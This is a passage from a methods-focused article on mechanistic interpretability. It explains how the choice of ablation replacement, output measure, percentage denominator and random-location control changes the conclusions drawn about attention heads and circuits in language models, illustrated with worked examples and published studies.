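The choice of replacement often changes the size of an effect but not the conclusion. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Replacing their activations with zeros lowers the score by 40.6 points, and replacing them with means lowers it by 36.3. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranks first for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between prompts, although the effect sizes differ.

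An independent researcher studied a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find the head that drives the feature, the researcher ran the model on 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A, where the expected next token is B, and ablated the layer's heads one at a time.

| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
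|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

When the researcher replaced activations with zeros, head 3 clearly seemed to drive the feature, and they had half-drafted a report saying so. When they used mean activations instead, ablating head 3 didn't lower the feature at all, and ablating any head in the layer changed it by at most about 14%.

The two methods differ only in whether they remove μ, so the fall of 57% depends on removing head 3's average output. The researcher's explanation is that the model had never processed a head output of exactly zero, so it behaved unpredictably. But the mean-ablation result may also be misleading, because the average came from the same sequences, all of which contain a repeat, and may have carried part of the signal that a repeat had occurred. Inserting head 3's output from matched sequences without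 a repeat would help distinguish these explanations, but the researcher didn't run that test. When the researcher ablated head 6, a different feature fell by about 30% under both methods, so the claim about that head is better supported, though all these results come from one layer of one model.

### Whether resampling is always better than averaging

*Causal scrubbing*, a proposal for testing interpretability hypotheses, argues for resampling over zero or mean ablation when the claim is that a component doesn't matter.

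The average of realistic activations can itself be unrealistic, and an unrealistic value can shift measured performance in either direction. Suppose setting an irrelevant module to its mean value happens to push a model's numerical estimates upwards. Ablating the module this way will then seem to hurt performance on data where the model usually guesses too high, and to help where it usually guesses too low.

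The third reason is that a constant removes variation the model may depend on. In the example given, a model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. If M2's mean output is zero, both zero and mean ablation trigger the fallback, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling gives M2 a nonzero but wrong output, so the model doesn't fall back on M3 and its performance falls.

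The objection to resampling is that it inserts evidence for another answer. The 0% score in the sports experiment reflects this, since every donor prompt came from a different sport. A resampled activation is realistic on its own but can conflict with the network's other activations. Using many donors reduces dependence on any one, but each run still contains a conflict. Mean ablation avoids choosing a donor, and if later layers respond linearly, it gives the same average output as resampling over the whole reference set.

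Resampling is the stricter test of whether a component is irrelevant, because replacing an irrelevant component's activation with one from another prompt shouldn't change the model's answer. But resampling tends to overstate how much the model loses without a component's information, so a mean or an optimal constant is better for measuring that loss.

### Choosing a replacement and reporting a second

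The first step is to write down what the claim assumes. The replacement activation should preserve that and remove what the claim is about.

| Claim | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs some output from this component | Zero | Mean over general text |
| This head carries information about which name is right | Matched prompts with different names | Mean over the task's prompts |
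| This component is irrelevant to the task | Random prompts from the task | Mean over the task's prompts |
| The model loses this much without the component's information | Optimal constant | Mean over the task's prompts |

When prompts differ in length, the average activation at the last position of the longest prompt may come from that prompt alone and so still contain information about its answer. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

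The second replacement should use the same prompts, components and output measure as the first. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran their main tests with zeros and reached the same conclusions when they repeated them with means. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a central comparison with zeros, means and matched prompts. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a secondary check with zero ablation exposed a problem involving one set of heads in a Llama model. The set preserved much of the accuracy when all the other heads were zeroed, but zeroing the set itself did far less harm than zeroing the proposed circuit. The suggested explanations are redundancy and the removal of other, interfering heads.

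The two effects don't have to be equal, because the predicted effect size differs for each replacement. A fall of 0.4 nats with opposite-answer prompts and 0.2 nats with means can support the same claim. The conclusion changes if switching replacements makes the effect vanish, change sign or point to a different component. The researcher should then report both numbers and treat the claim as unresolved until a further experiment explains the difference. In the Gemma case, the evidence supports the claim that zeroing head 3 lowers the feature by 57%, but not that head 3 drives it.

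## Choosing the scale on which the effect is reported

An ablation that lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong names from 3.0 to 2.0 has an effect of one nat. It also cuts the odds in favor of the right name from about 20:1 to about 7:1, but leaves that name more likely than the wrong one. As a share of the model's original preference for the right name, the reduction is 33% or 25%, depending on which logit difference counts as no preference. All these descriptions are correct, so a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can make the same component look important or irrelevant.

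### What each output measure registers

| Measure | What it registers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the right answer comes first | Any change that doesn't alter which answer comes first |
| Rank of the right answer | How many tokens score higher | How far ahead or behind the right answer is |
| Probability of the right answer | Changes in confidence when the model is unsure | Changes near 0% and 100% |
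| Log-probability of the right answer | Proportional changes in probability, even near 0% | Changes near 100%, and whether the right answer rose or its rivals fell |
| Logit difference | Changes in preference between two chosen answers | Third answers, and which of the two answers moved |
| KL divergence | Any change in the whole output distribution | Whether the change helped or harmed the task |

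Accuracy and rank can mislead a researcher who is still looking for important components. Usually many components contribute to an answer, and removing any one of them may not change which token ranks first. If removing one does change it, that component appears to be the only important one, even if it contributed no more than the others. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures at this stage. They consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished explanation, when the question may simply be whether the model still gets the answer right. They also recommend computing several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

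In denoising experiments, the logit difference can improve even when a patch restores no information. Suppose it is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. A patch that destroyed all information about the names would bring the corrupted run to about 0, which counts as 50% recovery. The researcher can detect this by checking the two names' log-probabilities separately. If the score improved only because "John", the name favored on the corrupted prompt, became less likely, the patch may have just damaged the model.

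### Floor and ceiling effects

A measure has a ceiling if it can't rise much further once performance is good, and a floor if it can't fall much further once performance is bad. To see how these distort effects, imagine a component that always adds 2 nats to the right answer's logit, in a model that considers only two answers. Here is what happens when a researcher removes that contribution on three different prompts:

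| Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Change in log-probability (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 99.8% → 98.2% | −0.02 | 0.01 | Stays right |
| 1 → −1 | 73% → 27% | −1.00 | 0.46 | Becomes wrong |
| −4 → −6 | 1.8% → 0.2% | −1.98 | 0.02 | Stays wrong |

The component does the same thing on each prompt, but its effect on probability is 46 percentage points on the second and less than 2 on the others. Log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall indefinitely, so the effect on it is almost zero on the first prompt and nearly the full 2 nats on the third. Only the effect on the logit difference is the same on every prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the logit difference a natural unit for transformers because the logits depend roughly linearly on the residual stream, apart from the final rescaling.

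These differences can also change where an effect seems to occur. In one of their patching experiments, GPT-2 medium completed "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, as it passed the last tokens ranked above it. Its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. After that, the log-probability levelled off.

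Because probability can't fall below zero, measuring effects in probability can hide harmful components. GPT-2 small has two negative name mover heads, which lower the right answer's score in the IOI task. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping names, they found both heads using the logit difference or KL divergence, but only one using probability. The right name is already improbable on a corrupted prompt, so restoring a harmful head can barely make it less probable.

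### Percentages and their denominators

A percentage requires a reference value that counts as zero performance. The share of performance that an ablation removes is

share removed = (m_clean − m_ablated) / (m_clean − m_reference)

where m is the output measure. Here are the results when the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.0:

- If the reference is 0, where the model has no preference between the names, the share is 1.0 / 3.0, or 33%.
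- If the reference is a corrupted run with a logit difference of −1.0, the share is 1.0 / 4.0, or 25%.
- Accuracy doesn't change, provided that no third token overtakes the right name.

The first percentage compares the effect with losing all preference, and the second compares it with switching to the corrupted prompt. Replacing every activation with its corrupted value would be a 133% fall on the first scale and a 100% fall on the second. The choice of scale matters most when the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer. For example, the 189% fall from noising the four S-inhibition heads is measured relative to a logit difference of 0. If the corrupted run's logit difference is the clean one with its sign reversed, the same fall is 95% on the second scale.

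A small denominator can make a trivial effect look large. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by only 0.3 nats, a change of 0.1 nats is 33% of that difference. The percentage also depends on whether the effects are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. In the three-prompt example from the first section, the average effect of −0.4 nats is 30% of the average clean logit difference. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives falls of 72% and 8% and a rise of 20%, which average to a fall of 20%. Papers should therefore state the clean, ablated and reference values along with any percentage, so that readers can recalculate it.

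### The MIB faithfulness score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. It expresses faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The measure m is the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to a counterfactual prompt. The replacement activations also come from the counterfactual prompt. The circuit scores 0 if its logit difference equals the fully ablated model's, and 1 if it equals the full model's.

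Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 and the fully ablated model has one of −1.0. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.0 recovers 3.0 of the 4.0 gap between them, so it scores 0.75. A circuit with a difference of 4.0 scores 1.25, and one with a difference of −2.0 scores −0.25.

A score above 1, like the IOI circuit's scores above 100%, often arises because the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. A score of 1.25 describes the model as poorly as a score of 0.75. A score below 0 means the circuit favours the counterfactual answer even more than the fully ablated model does. The circuit may include harmful components without the helpful ones that normally outweigh them.

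Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit can score exactly 1, and so seem to recover full performance, by including half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones. They call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence partly addresses it by penalising changes in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

Faithfulness also has to be weighed against size, since a circuit can always score 1 by including the whole model. The benchmark therefore tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to 100%, and plots faithfulness against size. It summarises the curve in two ways:

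- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best.

CMD is a better measure than CPR for an explanation of the whole mechanism, because it rewards matching the model, including the components that hurt its performance on the task, whereas CPR rewards finding components that help.

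Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. The benchmark joins the ten points with straight lines, which gives the circuit with half the connections 40% of the total weight. The four smallest circuits, with up to 1% of the connections, together get about 1.4%. A method that finds an excellent tiny circuit therefore scores barely higher than one that needs 5% of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda would consider that difference important, because they find recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

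The endpoints aren't intuitive either. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition based on the benchmark, reports CMDs between 0.69 and 0.75 for random circuits on IOI.

In the same competition, a gradient-based method had a CPR of 3.20 for IOI in Gemma 2 2B and a nearly perfect CMD of 0.04. These scores can't come from the same circuits, because a curve that averages 3.20 must be at least 2.20 away from 1 on average. The method must have produced one set of circuits that exaggerates the behaviour and another that matches it, and only the second set is evidence about how the full model works.

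### How the choice of examples sets the percentage

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains a misleading addition. One test used multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The researchers took the residual stream at layer 26 of a trained Gemma 3 4B and patched it into the original model on the same prompt. This single patch recovered 78% of the accuracy gain from training.

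The 78% figure covers only prompts where the trained model was right and the original model gave the suggested wrong answer. By definition, the original model's accuracy on those prompts is 0% and the trained model's is 100%, so the figure means that the patched model answered 78% of them correctly. It doesn't include any prompts where the patch replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Invented results for 300 prompts show how much this can matter:

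| Prompts | Number | Right after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trained model was right | 100 | 78 |
| Both models were right | 150 | 130 |
| Only the original model was right | 20 | 5 |
| Neither model was right | 30 | 0 |

The original model gets 170 prompts right, the trained model 250 and the patched model 213. The patch therefore recovers 43 of the 80 extra right answers, or 54%, compared with 78% on the selected prompts.

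The selection also makes accuracy start at 0%, so any disturbance that changes answers can only raise it, and choosing at random among four options would score 25%. Patches at early layers produced only marginal improvements, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation for the 78%. Patches from a model trained on its outputs instead of its activations also did little, but this is a weak control because that training hadn't made the model any less likely to follow wrong suggestions on such questions.

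Gautam and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is concentrated enough for a single patch to reproduce most of the effect. But a patch to the residual stream also carries over the results of earlier layers, so high recovery from it is weaker evidence of concentration than equal recovery from patching a single head.

The choice of test questions can even reverse an effect. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tests activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. In Gemma 3 4B, a vector designed to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, already had the higher probability. A test limited to questions the model already answers correctly would therefore make the vector look like a general way to improve accuracy.

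### Standardised effects

A standardised effect divides the average effect by a measure of spread, usually a standard deviation. This removes the units, but the result depends on which spread the researcher uses. In the three-prompt example, the effects of −1.3, −0.1 and +0.2 nats have a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.79, so the standardised effect is −0.50. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the clean logit differences, 0.42, gives −0.96.

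A third option is to divide the effect by the spread across components. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. This measures how unusual the head's effect is, whereas dividing by the spread across prompts measures how consistent the effect is. Dividing by the standard error gives a result that grows with the number of prompts even if the effect stays the same.

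Psychologists often call standardised effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large, following conventions proposed by Jacob Cohen. These labels don't carry over to ablations, because the effect is divided by a standard deviation that means something different. In psychology it usually reflects differences between people, while in an ablation study it depends heavily on how varied the researcher makes the prompts. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.01 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across nearly identical prompts. The standardised effect is 5, but the odds of the right answer fall by only 1%. Ablating another head might lower the logit difference by 3 nats on a tenth of prompts and do nothing on the rest. The standardised effect is only 0.33, although the ablation could change the answer on the prompts it affects.

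A large standardised effect also doesn't show what an intervention controls. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with the options labelled A, B and C in that order. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed only the format in which four models had to answer. For each answer format, they subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length and divided the mean by the standard deviation across prompt pairs.

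| Answer format | Standardised effect towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|
| Original letters | 4.94 |
| A and C swapped | 0.00 |
| The words themselves | 5.49 |
| Made-up codewords | 4.71 |

A standardised effect of 4.94 would be enormous by Cohen's conventions, yet swapping two letters removed it. The unstandardised results help explain why, since after the swap the vectors shifted the models' preference by an average of only 0.02 nats towards the intended meaning, but by 3.19 nats towards the letters that had originally stood for it.

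The vectors still worked with words and codewords, so the zero doesn't mean that they carried no information about meaning. After the swap, the effect still favoured the intended meaning in about half of the 12 combinations of model and label pair, so the average combines effects in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues describe their index as a comparison with random vectors, not as a Cohen effect size for a population. They also average over three phrasings of each question before calculating the spread, which removes some of the variation a user would encounter.

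*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a similar result with different tasks. When the researchers reassigned the output labels, the unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the steering effect didn't reverse. Part of the effect stayed with the same literal label, which counts against the idea that the vector represents "the correct answer" in general.

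## Comparing the effect with random locations

In the invented example from the first section, changing one head's output lowered the logit difference by 0.4 nats. Stating the effect in nats or as a percentage doesn't show whether it is unusual for a head in this model. To find out, a researcher can apply the same intervention to other components chosen at random and count how often the effect is at least as large.

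For a single head in GPT-2 small, the researcher can ablate all 143 other heads instead of sampling. Suppose 11 of them lower the logit difference by at least 0.4 nats, so that the head ranks 12th of 144. A head picked at random would have at least as large an effect one time in twelve, so the result is weak evidence that this head is special.

### Building the control

Most claims concern several heads at once, and GPT-2 small has about 481 million different sets of five heads. The researcher therefore samples:

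1. Draw a random set with the same number of components as the candidate set.
2. Apply the same intervention on the same prompts, and record the same output measure.
3. Repeat this B times, and count the number of random sets, k, whose effect is at least as large as the candidate set's in the predicted direction.

The Monte Carlo p-value is then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The formula comes from treating the candidate set as another random draw. Its effect would then be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that k or fewer random sets match or beat it would be (k + 1) / (B + 1), where each added 1 counts the candidate set itself.

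Many researchers use k / B instead, but Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. With 20 draws, k / B is at most 0.05 when k is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 9.5% of the time (2 cases in 21). Using k / B can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which stays at zero under any correction for multiple tests.

### How many random sets to draw

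The p-value is smallest when no random set matches the candidate set, so the number of draws limits how strong the evidence can be.

| Random sets | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 250 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

With five random draws, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, however large the candidate's effect. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses five random sets at each size when it ablates heads that may be involved in everyday reasoning, and gives a 95% confidence interval for their average effect. That interval shows how precisely the five sets estimate the average random effect, but judging a single candidate set requires knowing how far a single random set might fall from that average.

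The effect of ablating random heads can vary widely from one set to another. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested heads that help models continue a repeated sequence, a behaviour called induction. The language model Pythia 1B got 4.05% of the induction prompts right, and ablating 11 candidate heads lowered this to zero. Ablating one random set from the same layers raised it to 36.05%. Eight further random sets gave an average of 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. Comparing the candidates with only the first random set would therefore have greatly exaggerated the difference in accuracy.

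Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show that a finding can depend on how many random sets are drawn for comparison. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and ranked its heads in 12 ways by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. They then tested the top 100 heads from each ranking. One test steered the heads towards either the part of the image that held the right answer or a wrong part, and measured how much the right answer's probability differed between the two cases. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 candidate sets did significantly better than its random sets. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used a single random set as their baseline, and its score could have fallen anywhere in a range like this.

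In the other test, the researchers blocked the heads from attending to the image. For two of the rankings, this lowered the right answer's probability by 0.116 and 0.126, after subtracting the fall on an unrelated image. Blocking random sets of heads had almost no effect. With 20 random sets, the p-value was 0.048, but the researchers were testing 12 candidate sets, and the usual correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so they drew 250 random sets for each of these two rankings. None had as large an effect as the candidates, which lay 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the random average, and the corrected p-value was 0.048. Only the larger control could establish the same effect after the correction.

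### Matching the random sets to the candidates

If every component is equally likely to enter a random set, the test is usually easy to pass, because most components do little on any one task. Suppose only 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matter, all equally, and the rest do nothing. About 60% of random sets of five would contain none of the 14, and fewer than 1% would contain three or more. A candidate set with three of the 14 would beat over 99% of random sets, even if those three heads matter for every task and have nothing to do with the researcher's explanation. To rule this out, the researcher has to choose random sets that share the candidates' other properties.

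A random set should at least match the tested set in the number and type of its components. Removing 100 heads usually has a larger effect than removing 20. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has about 24 times as many weights as an attention head, so removing the layer may have a larger effect than removing random heads only because the layer is bigger.

Layer matters because some layers compute things that all later layers depend on. A companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), looked for heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week. In the model OLMo 1B, all five candidates were in the first layer, and ablating them cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero. But ablating sets of five other heads from that layer cut it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Most of the drop therefore didn't depend on which five first-layer heads were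 ablated. A control drawn from the whole model could easily have missed this.

To match on layer, the researcher replaces each candidate with another head from its layer. This can leave few heads to choose from. If four candidates are all in a layer of 16 heads, the other 12 can form only 495 different sets, so it makes sense to test them all. The researcher also has to decide whether random sets may include the candidates. If the researcher draws five heads from all 144, about 16% of random sets will contain at least one of five candidates, which makes the test slightly harder to pass.

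Heads in the same layer can still differ in how much they matter generally. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) used a layer of the language model Gemma 4 31B to control a simulated robot. Zeroing one of its heads lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while zeroing another head in the same layer lowered it only to 46.7%. The first drop is 3.2 times the second, but the ratio averaged only 1.82 across five random seeds.

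Bektursun also zeroed each of the layer's 32 heads in turn, and the candidate ranked fourth, both before and after a correction for the size of each head's output weights. The formula above gives a p-value of 4/32, or 0.125. The head matters more than most in its layer, but it is less exceptional than the ratio of 3.2 suggested.

A more direct way to match on general importance is to ablate each head on ordinary text, measure how much worse the model's predictions become, and choose control heads whose ablation does similar damage. This can be too strict, because if a head matters on ordinary text because it copies names there too, the control heads may include others that copy names, and the comparison could hide a real mechanism. Importance matching is therefore more useful for testing a claim that a component is specific to one task than a claim that it contributes to the task.

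Kadir and Sonntag tested for general damage differently, by building sets of heads that were likely to cause it. These included all the heads in three neighbouring layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. Blocking these sets' attention to the image changed the score by at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the 100 candidates. To check that most of these sets could do damage, they blocked the sets' attention to text instead, which lowered the right answer's probability on a text-only question by 0.23 to 0.78. Without this check, the small changes in score might have meant only that the chosen heads were unimportant.

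### Five heads in GPT-2

Huang ran both random and layer-matched comparisons on GPT-2 small, after finding an error in the ablation code. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes the heads together. The existing code changed activations through a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model's computation, but it placed the hook after this multiplication. As a result, "zeroing head 0" set the first 64 numbers of the mixed result to zero, and all 12 heads had contributed to those numbers. The correct hook zeroes the head's own 64 numbers before they are mixed.

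Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. A random-location control wouldn't have exposed the error, because the misplaced hook would have affected the random sets in the same way. Huang's code instead runs a test on a small model before each experiment to confirm that the hook zeroes the intended head's numbers and leaves the others unchanged.

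In the target task, each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang also tested simple addition for comparison. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of the additions, so accuracy was near its maximum on one task and at its minimum on the other. On copying, the right word's average log-probability was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44% and left plenty of room for a decrease. Huang therefore measured effects in log-probability.

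Using half of the 200 copying prompts, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects. Three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. The other half of the prompts gave these results:

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability (nats) | Middle 90% of random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| 1,000 random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| 1,000 layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

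No random set of either kind matched the chosen heads' effect, so both p-values were about 0.001. The chosen heads' 0.412 is the average effect of five separate ablations, not the effect of removing all five heads together. Huang had already measured every head once and built the random sets by averaging those measurements. Making 2,000 control sets this way took almost no extra computation, but the averages can't show how the heads behave as a group.

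The low p-values are also unsurprising, because the chosen heads were almost certain to have larger effects than random ones. Huang chose them for their large effects, and the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The result confirms that some heads reliably matter more than others on this task and that these five are among them.

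A larger effect from ablating candidate heads than from ablating random ones is stronger evidence if the researcher chose the candidates for a reason other than their ablation effect, because the prediction could easily have failed. In a small model trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, Xu chose four first-layer heads whose outputs had become much more varied as the model learned the task. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating other sets of heads from that layer left it at 83% or higher.

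Huang then tested whether the five heads were specific to copying. Ablating them had an average effect on copying 0.139 nats larger than on addition, which implies that it lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.273 nats, two thirds of the effect on copying. For random sets, the average difference between the tasks was 0.011 nats, and about 8% of the sets had a difference at least as large as that of the chosen heads (Monte Carlo p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274, though the chosen heads still had a larger effect on copying than both kinds of random set.

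For GPT-2, the evidence supports the claim that zeroing these heads harms copying on new prompts more than zeroing random heads or other heads in the same layers does. It doesn't support the claim that the heads are specific to copying. Huang doesn't claim to have shown what the heads compute, and didn't check whether mean ablation gives the same result.

But the specificity test may have been biased against the heads, because the model was much worse at addition. Suppose an ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 0.5 and leaves the other logits unchanged. If the answer starts with a probability of 44%, as in copying, its log-probability falls by 0.31 nats. If it starts at 0.06%, which is typical for the additions, its log-probability falls by 0.50 nats. The same change in the logit therefore has a larger measured effect on addition. The test would be fairer with a comparison task that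 the model performs about as well as copying.

In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the same procedure selected five heads that did pass the specificity test. The difference between the tasks was 0.492 nats, compared with an average of 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001). So the procedure can detect specificity when it is large enough.

### Random circuits

For a whole circuit, the equivalent control is a random circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues observed in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) that the faithfulness score of the IOI circuit was hard to interpret without this comparison. They tested six previously described circuits, two of them in tiny transformers compiled from known programs. The other four were the IOI circuit, a circuit in GPT-2 small that picks a later year to complete a date range, an induction circuit, and one that completes Python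 documentation.

Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to it, in at least 90% of comparisons.

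| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The main results list the documentation circuit as passing the minimality test, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections were significant, so its minimality is unclear. The other circuits' failures varied in severity. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the induction circuit on only 3%. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and half of the later-year circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

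Since few real circuits are likely to be ideal, Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The researcher picks a quantile, such as 90%, and tests whether the circuit beats more than that share of all random circuits. At the usual 5% significance level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100, because it could easily beat 91 by chance if the true share were 90%.

The researcher can make this test harder by using larger random circuits. The IOI and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, which is much stronger evidence than beating random circuits of their own size. The induction and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the connections.

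The results for removing a circuit were harder to interpret. Removing any of the four candidate circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could also include connections from the candidate, the documentation circuit no longer passed this test.

Removing the IOI or later-year circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement activations came from prompts with different names or years. This didn't happen with zero ablation. In the IOI case, this may be because some of the heads that lower the right answer's score lie outside the removed circuit, so they can push the score below that of a model with no information. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit.

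### Chance, ratio and difference

A random-location control can show whether an effect is larger than chance would explain, how many times larger it is than a typical random effect, and how much of it remains after subtracting the random effect. In Huang's study, the p-value was 0.001 against both random heads and layer-matched random heads, but the choice of control changed the ratio much more than the difference. The effect was 14 times the average for random heads, leaving 0.383 nats after subtraction, and 8 times the average for layer-matched heads, leaving 0.361 nats.

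A ratio is most informative when it is close to or below 1. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an automated auditor that checks interpretability studies by reading their reports and running their code. In one study, an AI agent claimed to have found a circuit that a model uses to handle unanswerable questions. The auditor's check of the study's own results showed that ablating this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of random ablation. The study's human reviewer had noted only that the justification was insufficient. Readers can make this check in seconds if a study reports the random control.

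Large ratios are much less reliable, because they usually come from dividing by a number close to zero. In the following results, Xu compared each candidate set with ten random sets from the same layers. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. OLMoE is a model related to OLMo.

| Model and task | Change from ablating candidates (points of accuracy) | Change from random sets (mean ± standard deviation) | Ratio | Difference |
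|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, later year | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | Infinite | 69 |
| OLMo 1B, later year | −1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | Infinite | 1 |
| OLMoE, IOI (name movers) | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 (as reported) | 17.5 |
| OLMo 1B, IOI (S-inhibition) | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| OLMo 1B, sequences | −80.5 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 23.0 |

The first two rows have the same infinite ratio, although one ablation destroyed most of the model's ability and the other did almost nothing. The zero effect of ablating random locations may be a ceiling effect, since both models got 99.6% of these prompts right before any ablation.

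In the third row, the ratio of 34 depends on an average of −0.5 points, which ten random sets are too few to estimate precisely. The standard error is 5.1 / √10, or about 1.6 points, so the true average could plausibly be −3.7, which would make the ratio about 5. The true average could also be above zero, which would make the ratio meaningless. Over the same range of averages, the difference varies only between about 14 and 21 points.

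Xu's S-inhibition result is an example of this. Xu first compared the candidates with a single random set, which happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, and described the ratio as infinite. With ten random sets, the ratio was 4.8. The difference also fell, from 37 points to about 25, but the importance of the effect was much the same.

Differences also have limits. In the last row, ablating the candidates brought accuracy down to zero, so the difference of 23 points might have been larger on a measure that could fall further. The difference is also only 1.3 times the standard deviation of the random sets, so ablating another five heads from the first layer could plausibly reduce accuracy nearly as much. With ten random sets, none of the five comparisons could have had a p-value below 0.09. Papers should therefore report the raw effect, the number of random sets, and the average and spread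 of their effects alongside any ratio or difference.

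## Comparing the effect with equally large perturbations at the same place

Ablating a head can do more damage than ablating almost any other head in the model for a reason unrelated to what the head computes. Replacing its output moves the residual stream by some distance at some layer, and any move of that size there may disrupt the later layers. A comparison with random heads can't rule this out, because most of them act at other layers and ablating them moves the stream by different distances. A second control must test whether an arbitrary perturbation of the same size at the same place does as much damage.

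Mean ablation replaces a head's output a(x) with its average μ, which is the same as adding the vector

d = μ − a(x)

to the residual stream. A matched null adds another vector of the same length at the same point, built so that it no longer carries what the head computed. The content effect is the part of the damage that exceeds the null:

C = damage from d − average damage from the null vectors

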